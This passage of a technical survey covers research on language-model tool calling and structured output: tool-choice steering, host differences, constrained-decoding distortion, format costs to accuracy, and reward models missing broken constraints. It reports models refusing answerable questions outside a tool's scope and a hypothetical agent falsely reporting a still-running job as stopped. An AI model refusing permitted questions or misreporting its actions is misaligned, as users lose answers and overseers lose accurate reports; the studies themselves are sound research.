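Lin then put the correct definitions in the system prompt and swapped the definitions between categories in the schema. GPT-4.1's score fell only from 89.6 to 86.7 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 lost about 5 to 7 points, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did slightly better than before. GPT-5.5 fell from 100 to 73.3 percent without reasoning, and to 75.8 percent with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5 to 7.1 percent, well below the 25 percent it would have scored by guessing, so it must have been following the wrong definitions much of the time.

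Newer models were not consistently better at ignoring the schema, and it isn't obvious that they should ignore it. Someone who sees only the system prompt might blame a trained habit when the cause was a forgotten line in a schema. Lin advises developers to keep each definition in one place. Requiring a reasoning field before the answer often helped more than moving the definitions, with gains of 15 to 24 points for models that had room to improve.

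The experiment used one small task with a single output field and no tools to choose between. Tool schemas have the same kind of description fields, so the effect probably applies to tool calls too, but its size could differ a lot.

### Deciding whether to call

Instructions about the format of an answer can change how often a model calls a tool. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) tested several prompt wordings on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model. Without a clause about the output format, the model called a tool in every episode under every wording. With the clause, it called a tool in 61 to 100 percent of episodes under four of the wordings, but in at most 3 percent under a wording that asked for only the letter of the answer. The model may have treated the request for only a letter as ruling out any other output, including a tool call.

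Giving a model a tool can also make it worse at answering questions that don't need the tool. For *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions that a model should be able to answer from memory, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They asked each question once with no tool and once with a related tool that couldn't supply the answer, such as a lookup for current astronomical data. They didn't tell the models whether to use the tool. Across six models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2 percent without the tool to 63.5 percent with it.

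| Model | Correct without a tool (%) | Correct with an unneeded tool (%) | Called the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 |

Llama mostly erred by calling the tool needlessly. Flash-Lite seldom called the tool but often declined to answer. It correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but when it had a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. An abstention test like BFCL's would score Flash-Lite well here, because it avoided calling the irrelevant tool in more than nine cases out of ten.

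Lack of knowledge can't explain the lost answers, since the same models had just answered the same questions. Paturi and colleagues suggest that models treat the tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. That could be a habit from post-training, but the study didn't test base models for comparison. It could also be a response to ambiguity, because an assistant whose only tool looks up the weather might well be meant only for weather questions.

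Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the system prompt raised Flash-Lite's score from 23.4 to 64.4 percent, though it also reduced tool use on some questions that needed the tool. This improvement is consistent with either explanation, but if the behavior is a trained habit, a plain instruction overrides much of it.

Models did not reliably do better after using the tool earlier in the conversation. After an earlier successful call, they recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool appeared, but they also lost 232 others. Each question ran only once per condition, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The effect also varies too much between models to predict how a current one will behave from these results, which come mostly from 2025 models.

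### Where the choice of tool appears inside the model

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried to detect a model's choice of tool before the model had written anything. At each token of a prompt, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it uses to compute the next token. For each tool, Wu and colleagues took two or three requests that needed it and averaged the hidden states at the last token of each prompt into a "tool vector". They predicted which tool a new request needed by finding the tool vector most similar to the request's hidden state.

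They could also change the choice. To move the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they added a multiple of the difference between the two tool vectors to the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_b - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_a).$$

Fifteen tools form 210 ordered pairs. Across eight instruction-tuned models, this change, with $\alpha$ at 0.7, made the model call the intended tool in 56 to 78 percent of pairs. Without it, the models called that tool in at most 1 percent of pairs, and random changes of the same size switched at most three of the 210. The arguments often changed to suit the new tool. For example, when a weather request became a web search, Gemma 3 4B replaced the location "Tokyo" with the query "weather in Tokyo".

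A change at the network's last layer affects only the first token the model writes, so it can't turn `get_weather` into `get_news`, because both names start with the same token. When such a change does work, it might only be raising a name's score, which would reveal little about how the model chooses. In the middle layers of three models, however, the tool vectors switched more calls than a change designed only to raise the name's score. So part of the choice exists before the model starts to turn it into a word.

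The method works poorly on similar tools. It never switched a call between `send_email` and `send_message`, whose vectors are nearly parallel. On real interfaces from the ToolBench collection, it usually moved the call to the right subject area but reached the right function only about a third of the time. A request about equally close to two tool vectors was more likely to produce a wrong call. Predicting wrong calls from these near-ties gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 on four models (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

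Base models from the Gemma and Llama families wrote tool calls poorly, even though the right tool could be identified from their hidden states. Gemma still did poorly when given the start of the JSON answer, so the unfamiliar opening was not its only problem. Qwen 3 4B wrote calls well even as a base model. In the middle layers, tool vectors from a base model kept most of their accuracy when applied to its instruction-tuned version. Post-training may have taught Gemma and Llama to act on a distinction between tools that they could already make.

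I think that reading is plausible but not established. A separate program that saw only the text of the request identified the tool about as well as the hidden state did. A base model's hidden state may therefore reflect that a request is about the weather without any preparation to call a weather tool. For instruction-tuned models, there is better evidence that the hidden state holds more than the topic. Steering between airline-specific tools, which all share one subject, still switched the call in 52 percent of pairs on Gemma 3 4B and 44 percent on Qwen 3 4B.

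### The same weights on different hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and many companies sell access to the same one. Its tool calls can differ widely depending on how it is served, even though the weights are the same. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post about the open-source serving software vLLM, reports a test of 4,000 requests to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On Moonshot AI's own service, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all of which matched their schemas. On vLLM, it made 248, of which 218 were valid.

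Most of the missing tool calls were never generated. A security check in vLLM had dropped a setting from the chat template, so the prompt no longer ended with the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continued the conversation in plain text. The template also turned empty messages from earlier in the conversation into stray code. The parser discarded calls with identifiers like `search:2` because it required the form `functions.search:2`.

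After the fixes, the model made 1,325 calls on vLLM, of which 1,007 were valid according to the post's table (its text gives 971). The number of valid calls had more than quadrupled, but their share had fallen from 88 to 76 percent, so a validity rate alone can mislead. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. The model by itself still made these errors, but Moonshot's service blocks them with constrained decoding, so the service's perfect record reflects the whole system.

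Moonshot now publishes a test for other companies that host its models. It checks whether calls match their schemas and whether a host makes calls on the same requests as Moonshot does. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that differences between hosts are widespread and that many early complaints came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports results from November 2025 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot's own service made 1,958 calls and the host Fireworks made 1,703, all of them valid. Moonshot's faster service made 1,984 calls, so the difference between Fireworks and Moonshot's first service was about ten times the difference between Moonshot's two services.

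Evidence from real traffic comes mainly from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to competing hosts. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, reports that how often and how accurately the same model calls tools varies between hosts more than standard benchmarks suggest. Clark compared the same applications across hosts and limited the influence of large customers, but did not publish the full data.

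*Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports error rates before and after OpenRouter began sending requests to better-performing hosts by default. The share of failed calls fell from about 8 percent to about 1 percent for the models GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, and from 5.6 to 3.5 percent for gpt-oss-120b. OpenRouter was measuring its own product, and the mix of requests may have changed, but drops this large are hard to explain unless some hosts were much worse than others. Oliva blames parsers more than quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory.

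These rates count only formal errors, so the server agent's call with process number 4172 would count as a success. According to its *Auto Exacto* documentation page, OpenRouter checks whether the arguments are valid JSON, whether the tool was on the list, and whether the arguments match the tool's schema. One bad call makes the whole request count as an error.

Hosts also differ in how they report a failure. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models in late 2025, using data from AI Ping, a routing service with which several of them are affiliated. Some hosts sent an error message inside a response whose status code meant success, and others sent an empty response with the same code. An agent that relies on the status code can mistake a failed request for a successful one in which the model returned no text.

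## What forcing the output into a schema does to the answer

Moonshot's own service passed every schema check partly because it used constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens so that the output will parse. Constrained decoding can also change the content of the output, and so can simply asking for JSON without it. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how much each reduces accuracy. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the schemas, tasks and length limits they chose.

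### How masking shifts the odds

To enforce a grammar, the decoder has to know which next tokens are legal. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual method. A parser reads the text so far and returns the set of tokens that the grammar allows next. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero, which engineers call masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. Then it picks a token as it normally would. If $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $x_t$ the next token,

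$$p_{\text{mask}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is allowed after } x_{<t}].$$

The last factor is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. A token is allowed if at least one valid output begins with the text so far followed by that token, however unlikely the model is to write that output.

Ideally, the decoder would sample from the model's own distribution over complete outputs, restricted to the valid ones:

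$$p_{\text{ideal}}(x) \propto p(x) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ is valid}].$$

A developer could ask the model for free text repeatedly and keep only the valid outputs. *AdapTrack* (2025) points out that this preserves the model's relative odds. If the model is twice as likely to write one valid output as another, the ratio stays two to one.

Masking does not preserve those odds. Suppose the server agent's final report has a `status` field with two allowed values, "stopped" and "failed". The job is still running, so the model would most likely write "still running", which the schema forbids. The model gives the token "st" a probability of 0.9 and the token "failed" 0.1. After "st", it gives "opped" a probability of only 0.01, and the rest goes to invalid continuations. After "failed", every continuation is valid.

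The decoder lets "st" through because "stopped" starts with it, and picks it 90 percent of the time. From there, the only legal continuation is "opped". Nine times out of ten, the agent therefore reports that it stopped a job that is still running. Under the ideal distribution, the probability of "stopped" would be

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1} = \frac{0.009}{0.109} \approx 0.083,$$

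or about 8 percent. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) traces the problem to the decoder's commitment to a prefix, even when the most probable outputs that begin with it are errors. As a result, masking amplifies outputs that the model considered very unlikely.

The distortion occurs even when the model has no strong preference. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and the grammar says that a string starting with 0 can continue only with more 0s. The 17 valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1, so each should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

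To correct this, the decoder would weight each token by the chance $V$ that the model, left alone, would go on to complete a valid output:

$$p_{\text{ideal}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot V(x_{\le t}).$$

In the status example, $V$ is 0.01 after "st" and 1 after "failed". Masking treats both as 1. Computing $V$ exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is generally impractical, as *GrammarRL* (2026) notes. Some methods therefore estimate it by sampling many times. *GrammarRL* instead trains the model with masking on and rewards whole outputs, so the model can learn to avoid prefixes that lead to bad outputs.

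Masking can also hurt the answer when the model's tokens don't line up with the symbols of the grammar. For example, a model may have a single token for an opening brace followed by a quotation mark. A decoder that handles one symbol at a time may block that token and force the model to write the same text as an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) finds that such mismatches can lower accuracy significantly, and proposes a decoder that enforces the grammar while intervening as little as possible.

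### What valid syntax is worth

Masking guarantees that a finished output has the right syntax, but not that its values are true or its decision is right. The server agent could still pass the wrong process number. If the output reaches its length limit before the closing brace, its syntax is invalid too.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a set of maths word problems that ask for a formula. A man hires a vehicle for a number of hours, some of them free, and the price is higher after the first paid hour. With masking, the model wrote a well-formed formula that gave the wrong cost. Without masking, it reasoned in prose first and came close to the right formula, but made a syntax error.

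A grammar can improve accuracy when malformed output is a large part of the problem. Banerjee and colleagues also had models translate English statements into logical formulas for a theorem prover, which can't use malformed formulas. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, masking raised the share of formulas that compiled from 54 to 77 percent and the share of correct translations from 18.7 to 28.1 percent. The grammar left room for reasoning in comments. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that small models gain more than large ones when the constraint matches the language the program must be written in.

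### The first reports of harm

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions made models worse at reasoning. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The loosest restriction let the model answer in ordinary language and then convert the answer to the required format. A stricter one asked for JSON, XML or YAML (another notation for named fields) in the prompt. The strictest was JSON mode, a setting that makes the output valid JSON.

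On the reasoning tasks, JSON mode did worst in most cases. Adding a schema to the request also lowered accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3 8B got 75 percent right in plain text, 65 percent when asked for JSON, and 49 percent when asked for JSON with a particular schema. Most models scored almost the same as in plain text when they answered first and converted the answer afterwards.

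One of the largest losses came from the order of the fields. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field. The test therefore compared answers written after step-by-step reasoning with answers written before any reasoning. JSON mode did well on several classification tasks, where it may have helped by narrowing the possible answers.

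*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a rebuttal of this result by Kurt, who reran the same datasets and found that structured generation improved the answers. Kurt attributed the original result to free-text and structured prompts that differed in more than format. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, a blog post that set out to replicate the rebuttal, points out that closed models don't offer all the kinds of constraint available for open ones, so Kurt's results might not apply to them.

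Tam and colleagues' own test of a newer method also weakens the claim. With a strict schema, GPT-4o-mini scored 3 points lower than in free text on GSM8K, 1 point lower on tracking shuffled objects, and 3 points higher on the last-letter task.

### Separating the request from the decoder

Asking a model for JSON and using a decoder that enforces it can each lower accuracy, but few earlier tests had separated the two effects. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick varied the request and the decoder separately in *The Format Tax* (2026). They define the format tax as performance in free text minus performance under a format requirement, so the tax would be zero if a format changed only how an answer looked.

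The study tested six open-weight and four closed models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a markup language for scientific documents. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. A fourth task was writing, which another model judged. For the maths problems, the required output had two parts, reasoning followed by an answer, so the models could still reason before answering.

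In the main comparison, each model got the same prompt twice, once with masking and once without. Across the six open models, the format request alone lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered them by about 1.6 more. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, reasoning task and format. In 36 of those, the effect was already present without masking, and in the other three it appeared only with masking.

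The table gives average scores over the three reasoning tasks, with the models' separate thinking modes off. The last two columns average over several versions of the prompt.

| Model | Correct in free text (%) | Change when asked for a format (points) | Change with masking as well (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
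| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Masking raised the open models' share of valid output from 56 to 92 percent, but their share of correct answers fell slightly, from 57.3 to 55.7 percent. In free text, they answered 61.5 percent correctly. Invalid output therefore can't explain the lower accuracy with a schema, since the scoring accepted correct answers even in broken JSON.

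By these results, better decoders could recover little at most on such tasks. D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had earlier helped develop a method for correcting the distortion from masking, so the finding counts against a premise of their own work.

Part of the accuracy loss measured in such experiments can come from scoring errors. On the maths problems, Lee and colleagues' first scoring program often missed correct answers wrapped in markup, and put the average loss at 10.1 points. When they used a language model to judge whether the answers were equivalent, the loss fell to 6.6 points. Older studies with simpler scoring may have overstated the effect in the same way.

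The lost accuracy seems related to how much the model writes. In about 71 percent of cases, the structured output was shorter than the free-text answer to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Models were most likely to lose a correct answer when the structured output was much shorter or much longer than the free-text one. This pattern was nearly the same with and without masking. It is a correlation, but it fits the idea that asking for a format leads a model to shorten or reorganize its reasoning.

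Asking for a format can also affect answers that need no reasoning. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models for arbitrary choices, such as the name of a tree. Models replying in ordinary prose said "oak" 94 percent of the time. When the prompt asked for a format such as JSON, answers became slightly more conventional on average, and a measure of how unusual they were fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six of the 44 models showed a clear change individually, but all six moved toward the most common answer.

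### Models without the tax, and a collapse under XML

Three of the closed models that Lee and colleagues tested lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format but masking didn't enforce it. GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did better on the logic puzzles. In a sample of the puzzles that these models got right only in a structured format, most of the free-text failures were real reasoning errors, so the template may have helped the models work through the clues in order.

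Structured output therefore does not have to make answers worse. But Lee and colleagues could not tell whether these models avoid the problem because of training on structured output, other post-training or scale. All ten models had been post-trained, so the experiment had no base models for comparison. The next section discusses this limitation.

GPT-5.4-nano's results hint at the role of training, because the model failed badly when the decoder enforced a format other than JSON. On the maths problems, masking with a JSON schema raised its score by about 2 points, while asking for XML without masking lowered it by 2.7 points. Enforcing an XML grammar lowered it by 59 points, to 29.5 percent. The model stopped doing the calculations and filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

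The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7 percent with the same prompt and grammar, so it is possible to follow both. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4-nano's training on structured output concentrated on JSON and didn't carry over to other grammars. If so, the failure is a side effect of post-training that appears only with a particular decoder setting. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and a fault in the serving software might cause a similar failure.

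### Why two studies disagree about Claude Haiku

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) reports a far larger loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models Lee and colleagues found unaffected. On 100 of the hardest problems from a competition maths collection, Haiku got 88.7 percent right when it reasoned in free text and 52.5 percent when the prompt required JSON. Neither that comparison nor Lee and colleagues' test of the format request used masking, so the decoder can't explain the difference.

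The schemas were very different. Fan's prompt was 1,774 characters long and required the model to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list the known values with their units and roles, describe possible pitfalls, verify every step and propose an alternative method. Many of these fields require text that doesn't help solve the problem.

All that text also had to fit into 2,048 tokens. Haiku hit the limit on 49 of the 100 problems, and 45 of those answers were wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, as Lee and colleagues did, Haiku's score with the long schema rose to 84.0 percent, so truncation caused most of the 36-point loss.

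| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Reasoning and answer | Nested fields, 1,774-character prompt |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 in the main test |
| Problems | 500 competition problems | 100 from the hardest level |
| Haiku in free text | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Change when asked for JSON | +1.1 points | −36.2 points |
| Change with an 8,192-token limit | +1.1 points | −4.7 points |

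Fan also tried a schema with only a reasoning field and an answer. Haiku scored 90.3 percent with it and 86.0 percent in free text in the same batch, which agrees well with Lee and colleagues' result. Most of the conflict between the two papers disappears once the schema and the token limit are similar. The harder problems may explain some of the remaining conflict, because they need longer reasoning and leave less room for extra fields.

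Truncation does not explain every loss. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3 to 34.3 percent under the long schema, although none of its answers reached the length limit and raising that limit hardly helped. Fan suggests that formatting and reasoning compete for limited capacity, so a model does worse when a task is already close to the most it can handle. When Fan asked for the same detailed sections in ordinary prose, GPT-4o-mini scored 53.7 percent. The longer instructions therefore account for about 9 points of its loss, and the JSON structure for about 19.

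Spare capacity is hard to define precisely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku were almost equally accurate in free text, at about 89 percent, yet Sonnet lost almost no accuracy under the long schema in the main test. Fan suggests efficiency as the explanation, since Sonnet's solutions had a median length of 94 tokens and Haiku's 665 on problems that both got right. But Haiku's longer answers may simply have reached the token limit sooner.

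The evidence that the long schema doesn't hurt Sonnet is also weaker than it looks. Sonnet scored 93 percent with that schema in the original batch, but 60 and 63 percent when Fan later reran it. Its scores under the other conditions tested stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic served the model. That is possible, but a 30-point drop in the condition under study makes it hard to conclude that complex schemas don't affect stronger models.

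The study gives only weak evidence that having to answer in JSON makes its strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, less accurate. The model's score on a set of advanced competition problems fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent with JSON. Thirteen problems changed between right and wrong, ten of them for the worse, and a split like that could easily be due to chance.

### When the format makes no measurable difference

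Yuan and colleagues tested whether output format has a causal effect on the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They compared plain text with JSON, XML and YAML on eight tasks, including school maths, letter puzzles, financial questions and code. The structured answer had a reasoning part and an answer part, as in Lee and colleagues' maths schema. They repeated the comparison with several descriptions of the model's role so that the result would depend less on one wording.

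The study reports no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Those scenarios are 24 comparisons, from eight tasks and three formats, each counted at two thresholds of statistical significance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the format had an effect in two of the 24. JSON lowered the share of correct answers on tracking shuffled objects from 99.2 to 96.5 percent, and YAML raised the share on a last-letter task from 94.0 to 97.7 percent. With 24 tests, about one such result would be expected by chance.

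A result that is not statistically significant can still reflect a sizeable effect. On questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 percent in plain text and 33 percent in JSON. The study counts this 8-point difference as no effect because the test could not rule out chance.

The results fit the other studies fairly well. GPT-4o already scored 94 percent or more in plain text on three of the eight tasks, and the schema was short. Fan also found only small effects on easy school maths, even for the models that lost the most on hard problems. It is hard to predict the effect of a long schema on a difficult problem from an average over tasks like these, or the effect on a short extraction task from Fan's largest losses.

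### Why a model needs room to reason

Banerjee and colleagues give a theoretical reason to let a model write before it answers. A typical language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps per token. If the grammar allows only finitely many outputs, such as "yes" and "no", the number of tokens is also limited. The model then has the same limit on steps whether the input is a page or a book.

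Such a model can solve only problems in the complexity class $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which contains what circuits of fixed depth can compute. Most experts believe this class excludes the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. If they are right, then under the proof's assumptions no such model can correctly answer that question with a bare yes or no for networks of every size.

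The limit disappears if the model can write intermediate steps, because each new token gives it another pass through its layers. In principle, a suitable model could then imitate any computer program, one step per token. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend the grammar $G$ for the answer with a part $R$ for reasoning:

$$G_{\text{new}} \rightarrow R\,G.$$

Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that they proved the limit only for finite sets of outputs. A schema with a free-text reasoning field allows infinitely many outputs, so the theorem doesn't explain the losses that Lee and colleagues measured. The theorem also describes only what a model could compute at best, not how a trained model behaves on ordinary problems.

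In practice, the decoder lets the model write freely until it produces a marker such as `<<`, enforces the grammar until a closing marker, and then removes the constraint. On the word problems that ask for a formula, this method scored 2 to 10 points higher than unconstrained reasoning across nine models.

The same experiment supports Lee and colleagues' view of masking. When the decoder enforced the grammar from the first token, the models scored between 1 point lower and 5 points higher than when they wrote a bare answer without constraints. Most scored lower with the enforced grammar than when they reasoned in free text. So on this task, skipping the reasoning lowered scores more than masking did.

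Lee and colleagues tested two other ways to separate reasoning from formatting. In the first, the model answered in free text and a second call converted the answer. Compared with asking for the format directly, this significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. The second switched on the model's thinking mode, in which it writes hidden reasoning before the visible answer. This significantly improved 43 combinations but worsened 11. Adding examples or a description of the schema to the prompt left most of the loss in place.

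For writing tasks, converting a finished text reduced the loss of quality, but thinking first did not. GPT-5-nano's quality score fell by 4.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX and by 1.5 points when it converted a finished text. Conversion requires a second call, which roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes the user wait longer.

A single prompt can have much of the same effect. When Fan told the models to solve the problem in ordinary language first and then put the solution into JSON, Haiku's score rose from 54.3 to 82.0 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4 to 56.7 percent. The JSON in this prompt was also simpler than in the long schema, so the order of the steps may not account for all of the improvement.

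### When the model has to call a function

Many agent frameworks can force a model to call a function. Fan had GPT-4o-mini submit each answer to the hard maths problems through a forced call, and it got 10 percent right, compared with 60 percent in free text. In practice, the model wrote only the arguments of the call, with no reasoning before them. Its median output was 328 tokens, less than half of what it wrote in free text.

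The forced call seems to have lowered accuracy by removing the chance to reason first. When GPT-4o-mini could choose whether to call the function, it did so on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57 percent. When it solved the problem in one turn and submitted the answer in the next, it scored 59 percent. GPT-4o, given the choice, often wrote out its reasoning and made the call in the same response. It scored 57 percent, about the same as in free text.

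A forced call can therefore score perfectly on tool protocol and very poorly on the task, so it is a bad test of what a model would have done without the constraint. If the server agent has to call `stop_process` in its first response, it can't look up the process number or report that the job has already finished.

The result comes from one older model, one set of maths problems and a function that only collected an answer. It doesn't measure how well models choose between tools or fill in arguments they can copy from the conversation. A model can pass on 4127 from `find_process` without a long derivation, but it might need one to decide which of several slow processes is causing a fault. In that case, a developer would do better to let the model write text before the call or to put a reasoning field before the other arguments. The reasoning field helped most of the models that had room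 to improve in Lin's sorting task.

The evidence for a format tax does not extend to tool calls. Lee and colleagues limit their findings to formats used for presentation, where JSON and plain text could hold the same answer equally well. They note that in function calling, the constraints specify what makes a call correct. A schema that allows only "gentle" and "force" excludes calls that would have failed anyway, so masking could improve an agent's results on tool calls even if it lowers scores on maths problems.

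## How training for preferred answers competes with an explicit constraint

Lee and colleagues had no base models to compare, so they could not trace the format tax to post-training. But there is a simple argument that training on people's preferences should sometimes make a model break an explicit constraint, because reinforcement learning turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour, and reward models give too little weight to whether an answer obeys the prompt. The first reason is mathematical, while the second depends on how real reward models behave.

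### How a small difference in reward grows

In the reinforcement learning step, trainers usually maximize the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, called the reference model. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y$, the trained model $\pi$ should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL term measures how far the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. A standard result gives the best possible model:

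$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting $\pi^*$ turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training can't change the first term, and the second is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose the server agent can end its work in two ways. It can write the bare JSON object that the developer asked for, or put a friendly sentence in front of it. The reference model writes the bare object four times as often, so it obeys 80 percent of the time. The reward model scores the friendly version 0.3 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, the odds of obeying are

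$$4 \times e^{-0.3/0.1} = 4 \times e^{-3} \approx 0.20,$$

or about one to five. Obedience falls from 80 percent to about 17 percent.

A reward difference of 0.3 is a mild preference. Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also uses. It predicts that people will choose one answer over another with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. For a difference of 0.3, it predicts that 57 people in 100 would pick the friendly version, but the trained model writes that version 83 times in 100.

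The amplification also works in the other direction. If the reward model scored the obedient version 0.3 higher, obedience would rise to about 99 percent. Under the formula, whether preference training harms instruction fidelity therefore depends on which answer the reward model scores higher. The same holds for any other habit it rewards, such as caution about risky actions.

The formula assumes that training finds the exact optimum, that the model can represent it, and that the reward model never changes. The example also assumes that only two answers exist. Real training stops early and covers a limited set of prompts. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, a habit learned on one kind of request can spread to others. The numbers in the example are not typical values, and neither the rewards nor $\beta$ mean much alone, because multiplying every reward by ten has the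 same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

### Whether reward models notice a broken constraint

Malik and colleagues tested reward models on 160 requests from real users. They added a constraint to each request, such as answering without the letter "u", and collected four answers, only one of which met the constraint. A program checked this, and people confirmed that the compliant answer was not worse in other ways. A reward model passes an item if it scores the compliant answer highest, so guessing would pass 25 percent of items.

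The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, passed 66.3 percent of the items. Of the 21 leading models in the paper's table, 14 passed fewer than half. The same Skywork model picked the on-topic answer 98.4 percent of the time in another part of the test, so the problem was not a failure to understand the subject or the question. General language models used as judges varied just as much, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 61.9 percent and Claude Opus 4 at 41.9 percent. Most of these models do better than chance, but a trainer who relied on them would often reward the wrong answer.

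Reward models do worse on instructions with several constraints. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 842 instructions, averaging 5.4 constraints each, and about seven answers to each instruction. They counted one answer as better than another only if it met every constraint that the other met and at least one more. They measured how well each judge's ranking agreed with this order using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings.

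The best of eight dedicated reward models scored 0.133. If there are no ties, it put about 57 percent of the pairs in the right order. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, scored 0.513 on the same task. When the instructions involved a system prompt, as an agent's usually do, no dedicated reward model scored above 0.054.

Judges do better when someone lists the constraints for them. Given a checklist, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609 and people scored 0.755. Wen and colleagues found that the models' main weakness was missing violations. In *SEQUOR* (2026), by contrast, four open models that judged one constraint at a time were reliable overall, and better at spotting violations than at confirming obedience. The violating answers in that test came from models told to violate the constraint, which probably made the violations easy to see. Both results suggest that a language model can often tell whether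 an answer obeys a rule when asked directly. Its judgment is weaker when it gives a single overall score, which is what most preference training uses. Verifiable rewards avoid this problem for rules that code can check.

These benchmarks don't measure the conflict in the example, though. Both research teams tried to ensure that the answer that followed the constraint was no worse in other ways, and Wen and colleagues removed pairs in which the answer that followed instructions less closely was better written. The results show that reward models often fail to detect a broken constraint, but not how much extra reward an answer that breaks one earns by looking better.

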